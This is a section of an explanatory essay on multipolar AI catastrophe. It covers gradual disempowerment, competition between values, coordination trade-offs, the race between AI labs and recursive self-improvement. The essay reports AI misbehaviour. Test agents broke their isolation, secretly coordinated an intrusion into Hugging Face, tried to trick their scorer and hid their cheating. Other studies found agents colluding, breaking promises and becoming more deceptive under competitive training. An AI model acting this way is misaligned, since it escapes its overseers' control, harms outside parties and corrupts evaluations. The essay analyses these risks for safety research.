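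Bales claims only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to investigate. He deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong and mostly sets aside benefits such as better cyber defences. His work therefore gives no estimate of how likely multipolar extinction is. Some expect his assumptions to fail before long, but he reasonably replies that even if they hold only briefly, how well people get through that period may matter. A society that has lost control of its institutions would be less able to stop a later takeover.

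Gradual scenarios may also assume too much progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) examines the mechanisms behind two of them, one by Kulveit and colleagues and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The paper grants that such scenarios have made the study of existential risk more realistic, but points out that they assume, explicitly or implicitly, that AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose power.

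This assumption is more of a problem if AI gradually weakens political and economic systems until they collapse. Chip factories and electricity grids need working supply chains and some political order, so a collapse could stop AI progress before machines could replace people. Humans would be poorer, and many might die, but the survivors could still be in charge. This difficulty doesn't arise if institutions keep working well but no longer serve people.

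### Whether good values can compete

In a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a longer-term problem that might remain even with perfect alignment. He separated the question of whether human workers can compete with AIs from whether good values can compete with bad ones. If human labour were obsolete but everyone had AIs perfectly aligned with their owners, people who value beauty, conscious experience or the prevention of suffering might still lose to people or AIs with "locust-like" values, which favour growth and power for their own sake.

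A common reply is that good people can copy whatever strategy works best. If the locusts send out fast spacecraft that build more spacecraft, others can do the same and later put the resources they gain to better use. The same patience could protect a caring AI from Hendrycks's selection pressure. The reply fails if the best strategy requires something that a group's values forbid. If the most efficient workers were minds that suffered, for instance, a group that wanted to prevent suffering could not use them without defeating its own purpose. A society that insisted on consulting everyone before dividing up distant galaxies might also arrive too late to claim any.

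Much also depends on whether latecomers can take what others have already claimed. A commenter on the talk guessed that letting locusts compete without restrictions would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. The commenter thought serious precautions would be necessary unless defence was known to have a large enough advantage in space warfare.

An expected loss of 20% of the future's value could mean a certain loss of a fifth of it, or a one-in-five chance of losing all of it. Only the second would involve a risk of existential catastrophe, since the first leaves most of humanity's potential intact. Neither reading implies a particular number of human deaths. Locusts might kill people to get the Earth's resources, but they might also grow faster than humans elsewhere and leave the Earth alone.

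### Drift without a dominant AI

Carlsmith's problem arises from competition between groups that already have different values. A related argument is that even well-behaved AIs would change over time, because the power-seeking parts of any system tend to gain influence over the rest. It came up in a 2025 discussion between Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and the AI safety researcher plex.

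In *2025 10 20 conversation with plex* (2025), plex wanted to discuss why multipolar worlds seem relatively unstable. Tang was more interested in how AIs might learn to cooperate, and described work on "organic alignment", which tries to make groups of AIs cooperative and less narrowly concerned with achieving goals. She also mentioned a theory of symbiogenesis, in which separate organisms combine into one. The result can look like a single agent from outside while still containing many.

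One commenter suggested that optimists and pessimists might disagree mainly about whether systems gradually drift towards seeking power in every respect that isn't held fixed. The commenter thought it mattered less how hard it is for an AI with a given amount of power to do irreparable damage, because without a singleton that affects how quickly the world is destroyed, but not whether it is destroyed.

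Suppose a town uses an AI only to manage its river. The AI contains many smaller programs, and those that win more computing time or a larger budget have more influence over its next version. If this influence never decreases, programs that seek power will eventually dominate, even in an AI with such a modest job. According to the commenter, a feature of the AI can resist this if a precise specification or a stronger system keeps it fixed. If only a stronger AI can do this for all the others, the argument leads back to a singleton.

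Living things show that checks can also come from within. Cells that multiply without restraint cause cancer, but most animals suppress such cells long enough to reproduce, without outside control. AIs may have another advantage, because software can copy itself exactly and check the copy for errors. Exact copying doesn't remove competitive pressure altogether, since an AI that never changed might lose to ones that kept learning.

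The speed of the drift matters more than the commenter allows. If the chance of an irreversible slip is 1% a year, the chance of avoiding one for a century is only about 37%. At 0.001% a year, it is about 99.9%. If the annual chance never falls, failure comes eventually in both cases, but the lower rate gives people a very long time to find a better arrangement. The annual chance could also keep falling as people and AIs improved their defences, and then failure might never become certain.

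### The price of central coordination

If competition causes the drift, the natural remedy is an authority that can limit competition. In his 2024 post, Critch thought the main way to avoid gradual extinction was for humanity to coordinate worldwide and permanently protect industries that serve people. Scott Alexander had already weighed central authority against competition in "Meditations on Moloch". He warned that perfect coordination under one authority risks producing a Stalin, while complete freedom from authority traps everyone in destructive competition. He ended by favouring something like a gardener for the whole universe.

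An authority strong enough to stop every competitor could itself become the dominant power. People would be relying on the AI's alignment if they gave one AI that authority, or on the leaders of a government or company if it controlled the AI.

Davidson and Hadshar examined a smaller version of this choice: whether Western countries should combine their work on AGI into a single project. This would not create a unipolar outcome by itself, because China and others would still have projects of their own. It would leave fewer powers in the contest, though, and it might make it easier for one of them to win. They found that most of the likely benefits were uncertain:

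| Concern | How one project might help | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Racing within the West | Western projects would no longer compete to finish first. | Regulation could slow several projects, which may also compete on safety and expose one another's failures. |
| Racing with China | Pooled computing power could give the US a longer lead and more time to slow down later. | China might centralise too, and a larger project might be slower and more bureaucratic. |
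| Theft of AI models | A large project could spend more on security and might have fewer systems to protect. | It would be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. |

They were more confident that centralising would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell access to their best systems to stay in business, while a single project could keep its best systems to itself. Fewer outside experts would then be able to notice if someone had secretly made its AIs loyal to a particular person. The project would probably also work more closely with the US government, leaving fewer independent institutions to resist a coup.

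Governments could try to prevent this by letting many companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by limiting what the project was allowed to do. Davidson and Hadshar thought such rules would be easier to reverse than real competition, because the project could survive without them. They thought centralising would probably do more harm than good, but they were very uncertain. They also thought nobody should be very confident that it would be good.

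Davidson and Hadshar's conclusion depends partly on how they rank the dangers. They put the chance of doom from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many others do, and doubted that centralising would much reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Someone who feared misalignment more and expected a single project to be more careful could reasonably disagree. Davidson and Hadshar also gave a lot of weight to the risk of a permanent dictatorship. That would be an existential catastrophe under many definitions, but a dictator needs people to rule and might well keep them alive. If only extinction counted, the case against a single project would be weaker.

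A single project might also do little to prevent gradual disempowerment. Even if one organisation built all the West's most advanced AIs, thousands of companies could still use them to compete with one another and replace their workers. Kulveit and colleagues worry about competition among the users of AI as well as among its developers, so a remedy would have to limit how companies and governments use AI.

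More limited coordination may be possible. Critch supported regulation that would allow many uses of AI but strictly ban fully automated AI research, because he thought an uncontrolled feedback loop in that research was the main way people could lose control early on. Enforcing one ban takes less power than running all AI development. The ban would address the danger of a sudden takeover more directly than the slow replacement of people in industry, which could continue with AIs that humans still designed.

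## 2025 to 2026: what the AI race and groups of AI agents show

Economists have made a first, rough estimate of the strength of the feedback loop in AI research that worried Critch. Researchers also have some evidence on whether AIs coordinate with one another and whether competition makes them behave worse. No experiment measures the risk of extinction, so this evidence can only make the assumptions behind the dispute more or less plausible.

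### How long leaders have stayed ahead

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 other models had taken the lead, each holding it for a median of about seven weeks. Of these, OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

A company can stay ahead for longer than any one of its models. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's own o1 replaced it, so OpenAI was ahead for at least 194 days in a row. But the lead also passes between companies. On Epoch AI's scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro overtook it 23 days later.

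Some leads are too small to show which model is better. In the June 2026 data, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.29 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.00, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader and notes that several leads would last somewhat longer if it counted only statistically significant increases.

By November 2026 Anthropic was in the lead. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI has revised how it calculates the index, as Barry (2026) explains in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, so the exact gap from the June scores may not mean much. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Fable 5.2 also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate index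 run by Artificial Analysis.

Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. An October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in hacking and cyber defence, which would probably matter more than most fields in a conflict between AIs.

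So far, this record fits Hanson's expectations better than Yudkowsky's. Many developers have improved their AIs at a similar pace, and none has pulled far ahead. But the index mostly covers released models, and a company may have a better one that it hasn't released.

Whether a seven-week lead is short also depends on what the leader could do in that time. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, an attack that took 12 days would succeed against a rival seven weeks behind, however quick the rival's defence. Nothing suggests that a current AI could permanently disable its rivals in 12 days. If a future AI could, a seven-week lead would be more than enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

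### Whether AI research can speed itself up

A close race could also stop being close if the leader's AI began to improve itself much faster. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make AIs more capable, more capable AIs contribute more to research, and the research produces better algorithms. In their model, the loop can sustain an acceleration if

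return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

They put the return to research at about 1, because research effort and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year. More efficient algorithms require less computation to train an equally capable AI. They put the effect of algorithms on capability at about 6.5, using Epoch AI's index. The remaining term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index must make AI research about 15% more productive.

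On these figures, doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the index. If each point makes research 15% more productive, 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, and the feedback loop continues. If each point adds much less, the loop gradually fades.

Cunningham and colleagues' rough estimate, as of September 2026, was 9%. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is

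4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09

or 9% a point. The whole product, which plays much the same part as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with uranium, is then about 0.6, still below 1.

The true average may be lower, since Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers probably overstated the gain, and engineers' work is only one part of research. But an average can also hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9% a point, but over the last four points it would be

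2^(1/4) ≈ 1.19

or 19%, which is above the threshold.

AI's contribution to AI research appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Both figures come from companies describing their own products. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic also claimed AI was already speeding up the company's work, but said no AI could yet design and build its successor without human help.

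An acceleration could stop if AIs run short of computing power for experiments or of good data, still need human judgement about which ideas to pursue, or improve mainly at tasks that are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics. A company with a lead in such tasks could still depend on other people's chip factories and power stations, as Hanson argued in 2008. In a July note for METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists called their calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

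An example shows how an acceleration could turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the best score rises by 15 points a year, close to its recent pace, and a rival is seven weeks behind. Its lag is worth

15 × 7/52 ≈ 2 points

If the leader's AI makes progress ten times faster, a seven-week lead amounts to about 20 points, more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the rival's progress speeds up just as much seven weeks later, its AI is much less capable in the meantime. Cunningham and colleagues also warn, without giving numbers, that small differences in skill between companies could become large differences in power.

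Today's close race is therefore weak evidence of how close the race would be once AIs did most of the research. Even then, the leader might not break away, because rivals could learn from any models it released, and it might run short of computing power before its advantage became decisive. The estimate doesn't cover the leader's aims, so it is relevant to P(U), the chance of a unipolar outcome, but not to how deadly that outcome would be.

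### What the agents in the Hugging Face incident did together

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research then spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying how the agents had behaved. They published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

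OpenAI ran the agents in separate, closed-off environments, but one agent found a way to leave messages for the others. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report, about 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were mostly trying to do well on their test. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the reasoning agents wrote down as they worked. The most common reason for joining the attack was to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that agents could trick it into accepting answers they got by cheating. Others joined to get the answers to particular tasks or access to more computing resources. Agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer, but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

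The incident gives some support to the view that AIs will cooperate without permission. Agents divided the work, shared what they learned and kept projects going for days. Some deliberately ended their own runs to collect information for the rest. Drexler's plan for preventing collusion relies partly on restricting how AIs communicate, but these agents opened a channel that OpenAI had not meant them to have. The incident also resembles the failures Christiano described in 2019, because agents pursuing a measurable goal harmed a company that had nothing to do with their test.

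The incident is much weaker evidence about AIs with different aims. One internal OpenAI model produced most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. Drexler wanted to use AIs that differed in training and purpose, so the incident didn't test that part of his plan. The agents also had little to fight over, because one could pass its test without making another fail. Two AIs that each aimed to control the world would find it much harder to reach an agreement.

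The agents only exchanged messages and helped one another; they did not merge. They worked more like a group of people collaborating online, which fits Barnett's view that AIs will get better at coordination gradually. But even modest coordination can be dangerous to outsiders, as it was for Hugging Face.

One incident can't show how often AIs would behave this way. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the intrusion into its own systems continued after 13 July, but METR's investigation didn't cover those events. It also didn't determine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

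### Collusion and bargaining in experiments

Experimenters can give agents opposing interests, which the agents in the Hugging Face incident mostly lacked. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), a study of AI agents in online marketplaces, cites research in which agents colluded without an explicit agreement when an auction repeatedly matched them with one another. Earlier research found that even simple pricing programs can learn to collude from their profits alone.

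Repetition matters because it gives each agent something to lose. Suppose two sellers earn 6 each per round if both charge a high price. A seller that undercuts the other earns 10 once, after which both charge low prices and earn 2 a round. If p is the chance that there will be another round, charging the high price is worth more when

6/(1 − p) > 10 + 2p/(1 − p)

which is true if p is above 0.5. The sellers can therefore cooperate at their customers' expense while remaining rivals, without trusting each other or sharing any aim beyond profit.

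Yudkowsky's twenty superintelligences are supposed to cooperate against humans in a similar way, but they might not have the same reason to cooperate. Sellers keep their prices high because they expect to meet again. Removing humans from power might happen only once, and the AIs would then have to divide up the world. An AI that expected its partners to cheat at that point would need a stronger guarantee than the prospect of dealing with them again.

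Other experiments suggest that getting better at pursuing their own interests doesn't necessarily make agents better partners. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) examines agents that negotiate by text with incomplete information. Training agents to maximise their own gains made them more deceptive, even though the researchers didn't reward deception. When two agents trained this way bargained with each other, they did worse as a pair. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading language models easily break public promises when it is in their interest.

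These results count against the idea that today's agents are naturally good at keeping deals. They don't refute Dai's argument about merging, because AIs that built a joint successor wouldn't have to trust each other's promises, and agents that can only exchange text can't build one. A closer test of his argument would let agents with different aims inspect a joint successor and decide whether to give it control of their resources.

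### Whether competition makes AIs less honest

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training AIs to win over an audience makes them behave worse. They used two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

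During training, a model wrote two messages about the same item. Twenty simulated people, played by another language model, explained what they thought of the messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. In a second version, which they call text feedback, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think.

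The researchers tested each trained model against its original version and used another language model to check messages for deception. In the table, a 50% win rate means training gave no advantage. The deception measured was misrepresentation of the product in the sales task and disinformation in the other tasks.

| Task and model (text feedback) | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
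|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception rose in five of these six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Populist language and encouragement of harmful behaviour also increased. In a separate check, real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulated audience.

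The best-known figures from the study make the effect sound larger than it was. El and Zou's summary reports a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The 6.3% and 14.0% figures come from different versions of the training. The largest change, a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen on social media, amounts to about 31 more false posts per thousand.

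Competitive success and deception didn't always go together, either. Llama became more successful on social media while spreading less disinformation. With the simpler form of training, the share of Qwen's sales pitches that were misleading rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its win rate was only 50.1%, so it gained almost nothing. Some of the increase in deception may therefore come from the training itself rather than from pleasing an audience. Training another copy on randomly chosen messages would help separate the two effects.

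The experiment also lacks much of what Critch means by competition. No honest company went out of business, and no customer left after discovering a lie. *Evolving Deception* (2026) comes somewhat closer because its agents adapt their strategies over repeated bidding contests. These agents drifted towards deception without being told to deceive, and honest strategies became a disadvantage. But the contests took place in a text simulation that may not capture how a reputation builds over a long time, and the researchers used language models to judge the agents' honesty.

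Neither study settles the 2021 dispute between Critch and Christiano. Critch could point out that competition gives companies a reason to train their AIs in ways that make them less honest. Christiano could answer that a model that lies after its developers tell it to be truthful is misaligned, and that better alignment methods should prevent this. Both could be right. A model that harmed the people it was serving while doing its best to help them would be a harder case for Christiano, but El and Zou didn't test that.

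The results also depend on market rules. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* looks for reputational penalties for sellers that would make honesty profitable even when the marketplace can't tell which claims are true. El and Zou based their test for misleading pitches on US law, which already bans deceptive sales practices. Such measures can work while sellers need customers and have to obey courts, but the companies in the Production Web eventually needed neither human customers nor anyone's permission.
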